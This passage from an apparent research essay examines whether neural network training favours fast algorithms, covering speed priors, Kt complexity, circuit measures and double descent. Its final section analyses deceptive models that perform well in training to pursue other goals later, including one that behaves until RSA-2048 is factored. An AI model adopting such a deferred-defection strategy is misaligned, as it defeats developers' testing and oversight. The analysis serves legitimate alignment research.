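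Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers directly on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. They also built a looped network that runs the same four layers twice, so any fact stored in those layers is available again on the second run. This network learned to answer every type of question. Its path is still eight layers long, so its advantage came from reusing facts rather than from extra depth.

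These experiments suggest how to distinguish the three causes of failure:

| Cause | Change that should help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Add layers and keep the training the same | Tracking 110 permutations instead of 30 |
| Method not learned | Change the training and keep the layers the same | Four-hop questions with enough training data |
| Fact stored in the wrong layers | Make the fact available to later layers | Repeating the same four layers |

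Few outside researchers can make such changes to a large commercial model. Erasing its chain of thought is much easier, but the resulting drop in accuracy could come from any of the three causes.

### Depth used and planning ahead

The number of layers that a hop takes varies between networks. In Yao and colleagues' four-hop model, changing the first intermediate person affected the answer mainly through layer 1, changing the second did so mainly through layers 2 and 3, and later hops used deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues' network used about five of its eight layers for the first of two hops. The tasks differ, but the results fit the earlier evidence that networks with spare layers spread their work over them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large pretrained models process hops in layer order at all.

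To measure how much of an answer a model has worked out before it writes its reasoning, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors at each point in its chain of thought. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, and had trained the smaller model on those tasks. The best predictions came from about three-quarters of the way up the network, at layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in the smaller model.

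One task was to tell whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The smaller model counted through the list in writing. The probe's probability for the right answer stayed at about 50% until the last digit, then jumped to 97%, even though the whole list was in the prompt from the start.

Probes at the start of the chain did better on questions about common sense and general knowledge, but their predictions were usually less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without a chain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early vectors contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a completed plan. The probes also couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where its length follows the length of the input.

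A probe can miss information that the model stores in a form too complicated for the probe to detect. Training also gives a model little reason to work out an answer early if it can reach the answer in writing. These results therefore describe what models normally do before they write, and models could do more if training required it.

Even the rough impressions can save computation. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write the first five tokens of its reasoning, then had it answer immediately if a probe's confidence was high enough. This cut the reasoning short on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, while average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by 0.03 points. On the digit-counting task, the probe's confidence was never high enough to do this.

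## How can a preference for fast algorithms be defined?

To find out whether training favours fast algorithms, we have to decide what counts as time. We also have to decide how much added complexity a given gain in speed justifies, because a faster algorithm is often more complicated. Theorists worked on both problems for computer programs long before anyone applied the results to neural networks.

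### Weighting programs by length

A prior is a set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before it has any data. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior whose hypotheses are programs that print strings of bits. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes this simplicity prior as

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output starts with x.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict what follows the string x, the learner compares the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a 100-bit program that takes a billion years counts as much as a 100-bit program that finishes immediately.

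No computer can calculate these predictions exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable method could eventually learn every computable sequence. We could run the method and, at each step, write down the bit to which it gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the method would never learn it. Prediction with the simplicity prior does eventually learn every computable sequence, so it can't be computable.

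The length of the shortest program for a string also depends on the machine that runs it. Switching to another general-purpose machine changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. But Sterkenburg points out that this number can be as large as we like, so for a particular string the choice of machine can affect the length more than anything else.

### Charging for time

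The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a cost that includes running time:

Kt cost = length of the program + log₂(number of steps it takes).

The Kt complexity of a string is the smallest value of length + log₂(steps) among programs that print it, where length is the program's size in bits and steps is its running time. One extra bit therefore adds as much as doubling the running time. This weighting comes from a search that gives every program a share of the time equal to 2^(−length). A program then finishes after the search has run for about 2^length × steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is length + log₂(steps).

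Jürgen Schmidhuber used a search of this kind, called FAST, to define the Speed Prior, first in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and then in *The Speed Prior* (2002). FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − length) steps. Phase 3 looks like this:

| Length of program | Number of programs | Steps for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 4 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 2 |
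| 3 bits | 8 | 1 |

Phase 4 restarts the programs from phase 3 with twice as many steps each, and adds the four-bit programs. A program finishes in the phase whose number is its Kt value, rounded up. For example, a three-bit program that takes four steps has a Kt value of 5, so it finishes in phase 5, which gives it exactly four steps.

The Speed Prior gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i), and within each phase it weights programs by their length:

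S(x) = sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (sum of 2^(−length of p), over programs p that print x in phase i).

Each phase of FAST gets half the weight of the one before because it takes roughly twice as long. Schmidhuber wanted the total weight of all data that take more than t steps to compute to be at most proportional to 1/t. He reasoned that if a machine with limited resources is computing our universe, observations that take a lot of computation should be rare. Taken literally, the Speed Prior also implies that the history of the universe has at most a 50% chance of continuing into the next phase of FAST.

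### Two programs for the same data

Suppose programs A and B print the same data. A is 100 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million). B is 110 bits long and takes 2⁸ steps (256).

| | Program A | Program B | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 2^(−100) | 2^(−110) | A, by a factor of 1,024 |
| Kt cost | 120 | 118 | B |
| Weight of 2^(−Kt cost) | 2^(−120) | 2^(−118) | B, by a factor of 4 |
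| Speed Prior, up to a constant factor | 2^(−220) | 2^(−228) | A, by a factor of 256 |

The Speed Prior favours the slower program here. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that the prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weighting each program by 2^(−2 × length) / steps. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has a lower weight within each phase. An extra bit therefore raises a program's weight only if it makes the program more than four times as fast.

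They therefore propose a variant that counts length once and gives each program a weight of 2^(−length) / steps, which equals 2^(−Kt cost). Under this Kt prior, a program that is one bit longer needs to be only twice as fast to keep the same weight. B is ten bits longer than A and 4,096 times as fast. That makes up for the extra length under the Kt prior, which requires B to be 1,024 times as fast, but not under the Speed Prior, which requires it to be about a million times as fast.

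The difference between the two priors matters less for long data. If A needs n² steps to print n bits and B needs only n, the Kt prior favours B once n exceeds 1,024, and the Speed Prior does so once n exceeds about a million. The simplicity prior favours A however long the data are. Filan and colleagues prove that in their variant, like the original, programs that are slower by a growing factor contribute almost nothing as the data get longer.

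### How well speed priors predict

A learner that uses the Kt prior predicts one bit at a time and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction. Filan and colleagues compare its expected total loss with L, the expected loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. If an algorithm can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time, to within a constant factor, then

extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D),

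where D grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of bits. If D is 10 and the ideal predictor makes 1,000 errors, for example, the learner makes at most 220 more. For a sequence that contains no randomness, the ideal predictor makes no errors, and the learner's errors grow only logarithmically.

The proof relies on the prior giving the data nearly as much weight as the true probabilities do. The Kt prior's weight is lower by at most a polynomial factor, whose logarithm grows slowly. The Speed Prior counts length twice, which squares the true probability. A sequence with no randomness has a true probability of 1, which squaring leaves unchanged, so the logarithmic bound still applies. But a sequence of n fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^(−n), and squaring that adds a penalty proportional to n, so the proof gives no useful bound. Filan and colleagues suspect that the Speed Prior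 actually does predict random data less well, but leave the question open.

Unlike the simplicity prior, both speed priors can be computed to within any chosen percentage error. The known methods take exponential time for the Speed Prior and doubly exponential time for the Kt prior. If some program can print the data in polynomial time, they take only polynomial time for the Speed Prior and exponential time for the Kt prior.

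The Kt prior takes longer because it gives more weight to long programs that finish quickly. After k phases of FAST, unfinished programs have a total weight of at most 2^(−k) under the Speed Prior and 2/(k + 1) under the Kt prior. Reducing this bound to one part in a thousand takes 10 phases, or 18,434 steps, for the Speed Prior. For the Kt prior, it takes about 2,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 600 digits.

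No method can compute either prior in polynomial time for all data. The proof adapts Putnam's argument. If such a method existed, a sequence constructed to make each of its predictions wrong would also take only polynomial time to compute. The method should then predict that sequence correctly after a few errors, which contradicts how the sequence was constructed. Speed priors of this kind are therefore mainly useful as definitions.

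### Timing a network

A network processes many different inputs, so there are several ways to measure its speed. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses "speed prior" for a class of measures in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). These measures include circuit size, circuit depth, and the worst-case or average running time of a program, combined with each other or with program length.

For the eight permutations, the chain and the tree tie on all of these measures except depth, so only a preference for low depth favours the tree. A preference for small circuits can work against low depth, since it favours a circuit with one fewer gate even if that circuit is ten times as deep.

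A standard network runs every layer whatever algorithm it has learned, so a soft preference for fast algorithms must apply to something the weights can change, such as the layer at which the answer is ready. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* suggests counting the neurons active in a forward pass, averaged over many tasks. In networks with a halting gate, the ponder costs described earlier penalise the average number of steps.

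The fastest algorithm can also depend on the machine. Suppose a Turing machine has to check whether a row of 0s is followed by an equal number of 1s. With one tape, it can repeatedly cross out every second 0 and every second 1, checking each time that the numbers left are both odd or both even. Starting with 13 of each, it leaves 6, then 3, then 1. For n symbols, this takes time proportional to n log n, and no one-tape method is faster by more than a constant factor. A machine with two tapes can copy the 0s to its second tape and match them with the 1s in time proportional to n.

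### Which measures need a simplicity term?

The weights in a prior must have a finite, positive sum, or they can't be turned into probabilities. Weights that depend only on worst-case running time can't meet this requirement. We can always add instructions that never run to a program, so infinitely many programs take exactly 100 steps on their slowest input. If these programs all have the same weight, the total is either zero or infinite. Average running time has the same problem, so both measures need something like the length term in Kt.

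A penalty on circuit size needs no separate term for simplicity. For a fixed number of inputs, only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. Describing a circuit of two-input gates takes four bits for each gate's type, plus more to specify where its two inputs come from. Penalising gates therefore also penalises long descriptions, and Hubinger says that circuit size contains an implicit simplicity prior.

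Depth is a less straightforward measure because a circuit can contain any number of unused gates without becoming deeper, so infinitely many circuits have the same depth. If we exclude unused gates and allow only two inputs per gate, the number of circuits of a given depth becomes finite, but a circuit of depth 20 with one output can still have about a million gates. A penalty on depth alone is the same for that circuit as for one of equal depth with only 20 gates.

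### Worst-case and average time

A cap on worst-case time can't rank the algorithms that stay below it. Minimising worst-case time does rank them, but only by each algorithm's slowest input. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard and need 30 steps, while the rest need only 5. One algorithm stops as soon as it has the answer, and another uses all 30 steps on every input. Both have a worst case of 30 steps, but the first averages 7.5 steps and the second averages 30, so only the average favours the first.

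*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports that Paul Colognese argued for using average time because unused steps on easy inputs could leave room for unwanted computation, including deception. But the average depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If one input in a million is hard, an algorithm that wastes 100,000 steps on it raises its average by only 0.1 steps.

### Would fast algorithms generalise?

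A strong enough preference for speed may lead a learner to memorise the training examples, since looking up an answer can be faster than working it out. Hubinger raises this as an objection to speed priors, because a lookup table is useless for any input that isn't in it.

Kt is unlikely to favour a large lookup table. A table with a million answers of 50 bits each adds 50 million bits to a program, so Kt would favour it only if it made the program more than 2^50,000,000 times as fast. The objection that a preference for speed favours lookup tables is much stronger if the penalty on time is heavy or the penalty on length is weak.

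For circuits, the result depends on the measure and the type of gate. The table compares ways to multiply eight permutations of five cups. In the tree and the chain, each multiplication uses its own lookup table of 14,400 rows. The depths are approximate.

| | One table for all eight | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 100,800 | 100,800 |
| Depth with two-input gates | 63 | 57 | 133 |
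| Depth if gates can have any number of inputs | 3 | 9 | 21 |

A penalty on circuit size rules out the full table. A penalty on depth favours the full table if gates can have any number of inputs, but slightly favours the tree if they can have only two. A commenter on Hubinger's post similarly points out that with two-input gates, a table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of rows, so a shallower circuit for the same function would beat it. Hubinger replies that algorithms for realistic tasks probably need more depth than the table. This seems right for a task like Rule 110, where the number of steps can be much larger than the number of cells.

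The commenter also proposes a measure that accounts for physical space. If every gate takes up room and signals take time to travel, a signal can reach only about t³ gates in time t. Looking up a row in a table of n rows then takes time proportional to the cube root of n. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 350,000 units of time for the full table and about 73 for the three rounds of the tree. Hubinger suggests that this is basically a circuit-size prior, but the commenter replies that the measure would still favour a slightly larger circuit that is much shallower.

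Unrolling a loop is a less extreme shortcut. A program that repeats an operation until it is finished must check after each repetition whether to continue. If the training examples never need more than ten repetitions, a program can save time by containing ten copies of the operation and no checks, but it will fail on an input that needs eleven. This objection matters little for ordinary neural networks, because they have no loops within a forward pass and so have the same problem whether or not training favours speed.

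Hubinger's most detailed example is a box of bouncing spheres. During training, the spheres collide almost only with their neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails when the spheres start to mix. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs, but if each sphere has six neighbours, only 300 pairs are neighbours. Checking only those pairs is about 16 times as fast, which is worth four bits under Kt. Even a compact rule for identifying the original neighbours would probably add more than four bits to the program, so Kt would favour the program that checks every pair.

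Circuit size gives the opposite result in this example. A circuit needs separate gates for each pair it checks, so the local version is about a sixteenth of the size. Hubinger replies that such a circuit could still handle collisions at new positions within a region, and that training data with enough mixing would make it learn the general rule. He also notes that an ideal simplicity prior is impossible to implement, so speed priors should be compared with methods that people can use.

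The laws of physics give another reason to doubt speed priors. Quantum mechanics has a short description but is very slow to simulate, and Hubinger sees no sign that the shortcuts physicists use to approximate it occur in nature. This counts against Schmidhuber's assumption that observations should be fast to compute. But Hubinger also argues that most prediction tasks concern larger things, some of which evolved to save energy. The brain, for example, has plenty of memory but is slow at long chains of steps, so a prior that favours speed might model human behaviour well.

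### Setting the exchange rate

Even if some balance between speed and simplicity works well, we have to find it. Consider the general cost

length + c × log₂(steps),

where c sets the price of time. The simplicity prior has c = 0, Kt has c = 1, and the Speed Prior ranks programs in the same order as c = 0.5. In the earlier example, A costs 100 + 20c and B costs 110 + 8c, so B wins only if c is greater than about 0.83. Proving that some value of c gives the desired result is of little use to developers who don't know which value it is.

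Hubinger considers circuit size the best solution, because it fixes the balance between speed and simplicity without a parameter to tune. But he knows of no reason why that balance should be right for AI safety, and no strong reason why it shouldn't be. Circuit size also wouldn't favour either the chain or the tree, since both have the same number of gates.

Another commenter objects that Hubinger treats priors over circuits and priors over programs as interchangeable. The commenter thinks that program priors give poor intuitions about large, randomly initialized networks, and that it is unusual to call circuit size a measure of speed. The commenter also disputes Hubinger's argument from double descent (the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow), because those experiments vary width rather than depth.

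The commenter thinks the most important prior for neural networks is the probability that random starting weights produce each function. In the limit of infinite width, training barely changes the network's initial features, so a fast circuit that random weights are very unlikely to contain would have almost no effect on the output. Real networks have finite width and learn new features, so whether they favour fast algorithms also depends on how training changes the starting weights.

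## Does ordinary training favour fast algorithms?

The loss in ordinary training measures only how far a network's outputs are from the right ones. A standard network runs every layer regardless of its weights, so finishing an algorithm in fewer layers does not in itself lower the loss. If training does favour fast algorithms, it must be because they tend to have some other property that training favours.

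### How speed could matter indirectly

A fast algorithm leaves layers free for other work. Suppose an eight-layer network has to multiply eight permutations and then do three more layers of work on the product. With the chain, the multiplication takes seven layers and the whole task takes ten, so the network can't finish. With the tree, the multiplication takes three layers and the whole task takes six. This situation may be common in language models, which use the same layers for many tasks. But the tree helps here only because the chain would push the longer task past the hard limit on depth. If nothing has to follow the product, the free layers bring no benefit.

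The tree may also need fewer weights. A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so the four multiplications in the tree's first round can share one set. The tree needs three sets, one for each round, while the chain needs seven because each of its multiplications happens in a different layer. Training with few neurons or a penalty on large weights would therefore favour the tree. This advantage comes from sharing weights rather than from speed, and it would mostly disappear in a looped transformer, where the chain could also reuse one set.

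Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, can also favour spreading work over many layers, because it adds up the squares of the weights. Suppose the network has to raise some number in its internal vector by 1. One layer can add a constant of 1, for a penalty of 1, or ten layers can each add 0.1, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If each contribution has to pass through two weights in a row, as in a feed-forward network, the penalty is 2 whether the network uses one layer or ten. Finishing early doesn't lower the penalty in either case. This may partly explain why the transformers in the 2026 experiment on synthetic data spread their computation over spare layers.

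Finally, shallow algorithms may be easier to learn because the later steps of a chain are of little use until the earlier ones work, as suggested earlier for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. This favours algorithms with few dependent steps, but it could just as well produce several rough shortcuts as one fast, exact method.

### Few gates instead of little time

Jacot (2026) gives the most detailed mathematical argument for a related preference, for algorithms that use fewer operations. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* argues that training a residual network (ResNet) approximately finds the smallest circuit that fits the data. Each layer of a ResNet adds its output to the existing vector, as in a transformer, but Jacot's networks have no attention, so the theorems don't directly cover transformers.

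The outputs of these networks are real numbers, which a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate. Jacot therefore defines

C(f, ε) = the fewest gates in any circuit that computes f with an average error of at most ε.

He classifies functions by an exponent γ, where C(f, ε) grows no faster than ε^(−γ) as the error ε shrinks. Halving the error takes at most about twice as many gates if γ is 1, and eight times as many if γ is 3.

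Something changes when γ is greater than 2. Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples, and an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Jacot calls functions with γ above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo", and measures how hard each one is with a norm:

norm(f)^γ = the largest value of ε^γ × C(f, ε), over all ε.

He proves that the norm of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their norms, however many functions there are. Up to that constant, the norm is convex, so a mixture of functions is no harder to compute than its parts are on average.

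To see why, suppose we want the average of a million functions. Running a circuit for each would take a million times as many gates as running one, but we can instead average a random sample of them. Rough versions of the circuits are small, so we can run many of them. The corrections that make them accurate need large circuits, but the corrections are small numbers, so a few samples are enough to estimate their average. For an error of 0.01, the sampling takes on the order of 10,000 circuits. A function with γ = 3 may already need a million gates at that accuracy, so the sampling adds little. A function with γ = 1 needs only about 100 gates, so a mixture of such functions can need many more gates than any one of them.

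Convexity matters because no known method of finding the smallest circuit is much better than trying every circuit. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a method that improves its solution gradually has a chance of finding the best one.

Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, which puts them far inside this regime. At that value, halving the error could take about 260,000 times as many gates. The estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues' measurements of how slowly the loss falls as the training data grow. It assumes that the models learn about as fast as Jacot's formula allows, and the formula is for squared error, whereas language models minimise a different loss. I would treat the figure as very rough, though γ could be much lower and still exceed 2.

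### From gates to weights

Training adjusts weights, so Jacot needs a measure of complexity that can be computed from them. The simplest version is

R = sum over all weights of |weight| × (change in the output per unit change in that weight).

If R is small, most of the network's connections are unnecessary. We can delete connections at random, keeping the important ones with higher probability, and scale up those that remain to compensate. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. This argument is approximate, and the proofs use a stricter version of R that also controls how errors grow in later layers.

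Suppose ResNets can approximate a function with an R that grows as ε^(1−ω), where ω > 1. Then R²/ε² grows as ε^(−2ω), so the function has circuits with an exponent of about 2ω. Conversely, if a function is smooth enough and has circuits with an exponent just below ω, ResNets can approximate it with an R that grows no faster than ε^(1−ω).

The bounds don't quite match, because translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can double the exponent, which squares the number of gates. A circuit with 1,000 gates could become one with a million. Minimising R would therefore guarantee only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest one. This would still rule out some solutions. For eight permutations, the tree uses tables with 100,800 rows in total, the square of which is about 10 billion, while the single table has 4.3 × 10¹⁶ rows. This comparison ignores the constants in the theorem,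 which could be large.

Jacot suspects that the worst case applies only to functions whose intermediate results are very irregular. An earlier result implies a much smaller gap for functions built from smooth steps. If each step has ten inputs and can be differentiated once, the guaranteed exponent is 13, compared with an ideal of 10.

R also measures smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold takes very few gates to compute, but a ResNet needs large weights to approximate the jump. Minimising R could therefore lead to a smooth function that takes more gates.

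None of this is about serial time, and a preference for small circuits still can't choose between the chain and the tree. One half of the proof does use a measure that favours shallow circuits:

size = (n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2), where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of gates in each layer.

If we count each multiplication as one gate, the chain scores 18.5 and the tree 11.5. But Jacot says this measure is probably an artefact of the proof or of how he defined R, and it doesn't appear in the other half.

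It is unclear whether real training minimises R at all. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, whereas R sums the size of each weight multiplied by its effect on the output. Jacot presents the theorem as a first step and says the next is to study how gradient descent moves through the space of weights. His early results suggest that the main difficulty will be proving that training escapes saddles, which are places where the loss is nearly flat but can still be lowered by moving nearby. He thinks each escape may correspond to learning a new part of the circuit.

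If so, training could find large circuits only when they break up into smaller ones. Suppose that finding a circuit of k gates takes 2^k steps. Finding ten separate circuits of 20 gates would take about 10 million steps, while finding a single circuit of 200 gates would take more than 10⁶⁰. Training would then favour algorithms with parts that it can learn separately, even if there were a smaller circuit that couldn't be split up. The paper has no experiments, so this is a conjecture about real networks.

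### What experiments on trained networks measure

Researchers have found several preferences in trained networks that people sometimes describe as preferences for simplicity or speed. They differ in what they measure:

| Preference for | Measurement | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple functions | How much the list of outputs can be compressed | Description length |
| Low effective depth | The first layer that separates the classes | Speed |
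| Low rank | The number of independent directions in the internal vectors | Size |
| Low sensitivity | The number of input bits that would change the output | None of speed, size or description length |

There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary training favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with choosing weights at random until the network fits the training data. They estimated how likely each method was to produce each function, for a range of networks and datasets, and the two sets of probabilities were closely correlated. Random weights also strongly favoured simple functions, so most of SGD's bias towards them could come from how the architecture turns weights into functions.

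The match isn't perfect. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random and SGD-trained networks that fit small training sets without error. Wider networks did better on new data because of SGD rather than the architecture. Deeper networks did worse, and this effect was similar in random and trained networks. The way training finds a solution therefore matters, at least when data are scarce.

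These experiments examine which function a network learns, regardless of the algorithm it uses to compute that function. The chain and the tree compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions is no reason to expect one rather than the other. A short description also doesn't guarantee a short computation, as Rule 110 illustrates.

Galanti and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring speed. They trained deep networks to classify images and measured each network's effective depth, which is the first layer at which nearly every training example's vector is closer to the average vector of its own class than to that of any other class. They found that SGD tends to produce networks with a small effective depth, even when many more layers are available. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, which made the data harder to fit, the effective depth increased.

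This is the best evidence here that ordinary training can produce answers early. But a layer can separate the classes before the network has finished computing, and classifying images is very different from following a chain of steps. The transformers that spread their computation over spare layers are evidence against early answers. Both results may be right, since they come from different architectures and tasks.

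A paper by Huh and colleagues (2021), sometimes grouped with this work, found that deeper networks tend to learn internal vectors of lower effective rank. If a layer's vectors have 1,000 entries each but nearly all the vectors lie close to a plane, their effective rank is about 2. Low rank is a kind of simplicity, but it doesn't imply that the computation finishes early, because a network can keep its vectors in a plane and still change them at every layer.

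### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, 101 on every 101-bit string, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd. The majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are 1, has an average sensitivity of only about 8 over all 101-bit strings, because flipping one bit can change its output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by one.

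Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove that transformers computing highly sensitive functions are at isolated points in the space of weights. A small change to the weights ruins the function, so training has trouble finding these points and tends to find less sensitive functions that also fit the data. This helps explain why parity is so hard for transformers to learn on long strings.

Speed doesn't explain the difference between parity and majority. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute both, so both are shallow in the sense that matters for transformers. A function that is slow to compute can also have low sensitivity. If a function ignores all but 10 of its 1,000 input bits, its sensitivity is at most 10, no matter how long the computation on those 10 bits takes.

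The preference for low sensitivity favours written reasoning for parity. If the model writes the running result after each bit, every step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit. So the preference can push a model towards a method with many more serial steps than a direct answer.

### Does training reward error correction?

A preference for robust algorithms could even favour slower ones. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, makes this argument using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters can have the same effect. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, the total weight of the settings around a given solution is roughly proportional to

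e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ),

where λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. If two solutions fit equally well and there are 1,000 examples, lowering λ by 1 makes a solution about 1,000 times as likely.

In simple models, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the output, so each one adds ½. Murfet shows that λ can be lower for programs that correct their own errors. His universal machine reads a program's symbols as it runs and misreads a given symbol with probability ε. When ε is small, the loss normally grows as ε², but it grows no faster than ε³ if the program still gives the right answer after any single misreading. More of the nearby settings then fit the data almost perfectly, which lowers λ. In general, a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ if the program can tolerate s misreadings of it.

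A simple way to correct errors is to run the program three times and take a majority vote. If one run has a 1% chance of going wrong, the vote fails only about 0.03% of the time. Suppose the original program has 100 symbols and each contributes ½ to λ, for a total of 50. If voting reduces each symbol's contribution to ⅓ and the contributions simply add up, λ falls to about 33. The instructions for voting could then take up to 33 more symbols before the advantage disappears. The new program would have a higher Levin Kt complexity, because it is longer and takes three times as long to run.

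A neural network could instead run three copies of a computation side by side, rather than one after another, and compare the results. This would take more neurons but hardly any more depth. The preference for error correction would then conflict more with the preference for small circuits that Jacot describes than with a preference for low serial depth.

Murfet cautions that nobody knows whether training neural networks rewards error correction at run time, and that the relationship between Bayesian learning and SGD isn't well understood. He suggests backup heads as a possible example of such error correction. These are attention heads in transformers that take over when researchers disable another head. They show that some networks have redundancy, but the redundancy could have arisen for other reasons.

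### The argument from double descent

The smallest network that fits its training data often does very badly on new data, which we might not expect if smaller or faster models were the right ones to choose. In double descent, test error peaks where the network can barely fit its training data. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports this peak in several kinds of network, including transformers, when training doesn't use techniques to prevent overfitting.

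*Musings on the Speed Prior* uses this as an argument against speed priors. A larger network takes more operations to run, so the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that does, and that network is right at the peak. If a speed prior favours such networks, it favours some of the worst ones available.

The commenter mentioned earlier objected that these experiments vary only width. If so, the networks on either side of the peak take about the same number of serial steps, and the argument may count against minimising total work but doesn't apply to minimising depth. Hubinger makes a similar concession, and points out that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth needn't harm performance. However, this reply doesn't defend minimising circuit size, the measure he otherwise likes best.

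A better reply on behalf of circuit size is that the size of a network is not the size of the algorithm it has learned. Double descent compares networks of different sizes, whereas a soft preference for small circuits acts among the algorithms that fit in the same network. A small network that barely fits the data may have only one way to do so, possibly a complicated one. A large network has many ways, so a preference can have more effect on which one it learns. *Inductive biases stick around* argues along these lines that larger models may generalise better because they are simpler. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* even treats double descent as strong evidence that training has implicit preferences for both simplicity and speed.

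The evidence that training favours simple solutions seems reasonable. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) also reports that researchers believe double descent results from an implicit bias of training. But the improvement in wide networks doesn't show that training favours fast algorithms, since any preference for solutions that work well on new data would produce it.

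In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) varied depth separately from width. They trained image-recognition ResNets with up to 100 layers on 25,000 pictures, at each of three widths. As they added layers, the loss on new pictures fell at first, then rose and didn't come down again. All the networks could fit the training data almost perfectly, so the researchers attribute the rise to the deeper networks' extra capacity rather than to difficulty in training.

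They found the same pattern in a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks, which removes the effects of width and random starting weights. They traced the problem in a simplified linear version, where deeper networks relied more on the brightness of single pixels and less on how pixels relate to one another, which is a poor way to recognise images. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that the harm from extra depth comes from the architecture.

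Other experiments have found that deeper image networks do better, but Nichani and colleagues note that those networks didn't fit their training data perfectly. Large language models usually don't either, so their result may not carry over to language models. Their result also concerns how many layers a network has, not how many its algorithm needs. Penalising depth would have helped the deepest of their image networks, but choosing the shallowest one that fit the data would have made the results worse.

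## Would a preference for speed select against deceptive models?

Ordinary training may not favour fast algorithms, but developers could add a penalty for slow ones. Some AI safety researchers have suggested such a penalty to protect against deceptive models, meaning models that perform well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Such a model might aim to acquire money, and give helpful answers because the developers would otherwise change its weights. In training it behaves like a model that is only trying to help, so developers can't easily tell the two apart by testing them. But the deceptive model may need more computation to reach the same answers.

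### Skipping the question

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. Suppose that a circuit of a million gates predicts the weather, and that 2,000 of those gates work out whether predicting well serves the circuit's goals. On every training input, they output "yes", so we could replace them with a constant "yes". The new circuit would make the same predictions in training and could never decide to stop predicting well. It would also be smaller, so the deceptive circuit wasn't the smallest one.

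Christiano suspects that this is right but doesn't claim to have proved it. The reasoning about goals may be tangled up with the reasoning about the weather, or even encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure could turn the deceptive circuit into the smaller one. A proof would then have to show that the smaller circuit exists without building it. He also doubts that the question matters much in itself, because almost all realistic training also strongly favours simplicity.

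The argument is about total work. Deleting gates reduces serial depth only if they are on the longest path. Some gates could compute whether to predict well while others analyse the weather, and a penalty on depth alone would not discourage the extra gates.

### Storing a goal or working it out

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) adds simplicity to the comparison. It considers models that search for actions that achieve some goal, and compares three of them:

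| Model | What it stores | What it works out on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A rule for recognising what the task rewards | How to do the task |
| Slow deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | That it should do well in training, what the task rewards, and how to do the task |
| Fast deceptive | The rule, its own goal, and a test for whether training is over | Whether training is over, and how to do the task |

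The fast deceptive model might check whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a number too large for any existing computer to factor, and behave well until someone has. It is slightly longer and slower than the honest model, so neither a preference for speed nor a preference for shortness favours it. The slow deceptive model is slower than the honest one but can be shorter, so the outcome depends on how strongly training favours speed relative to shortness.

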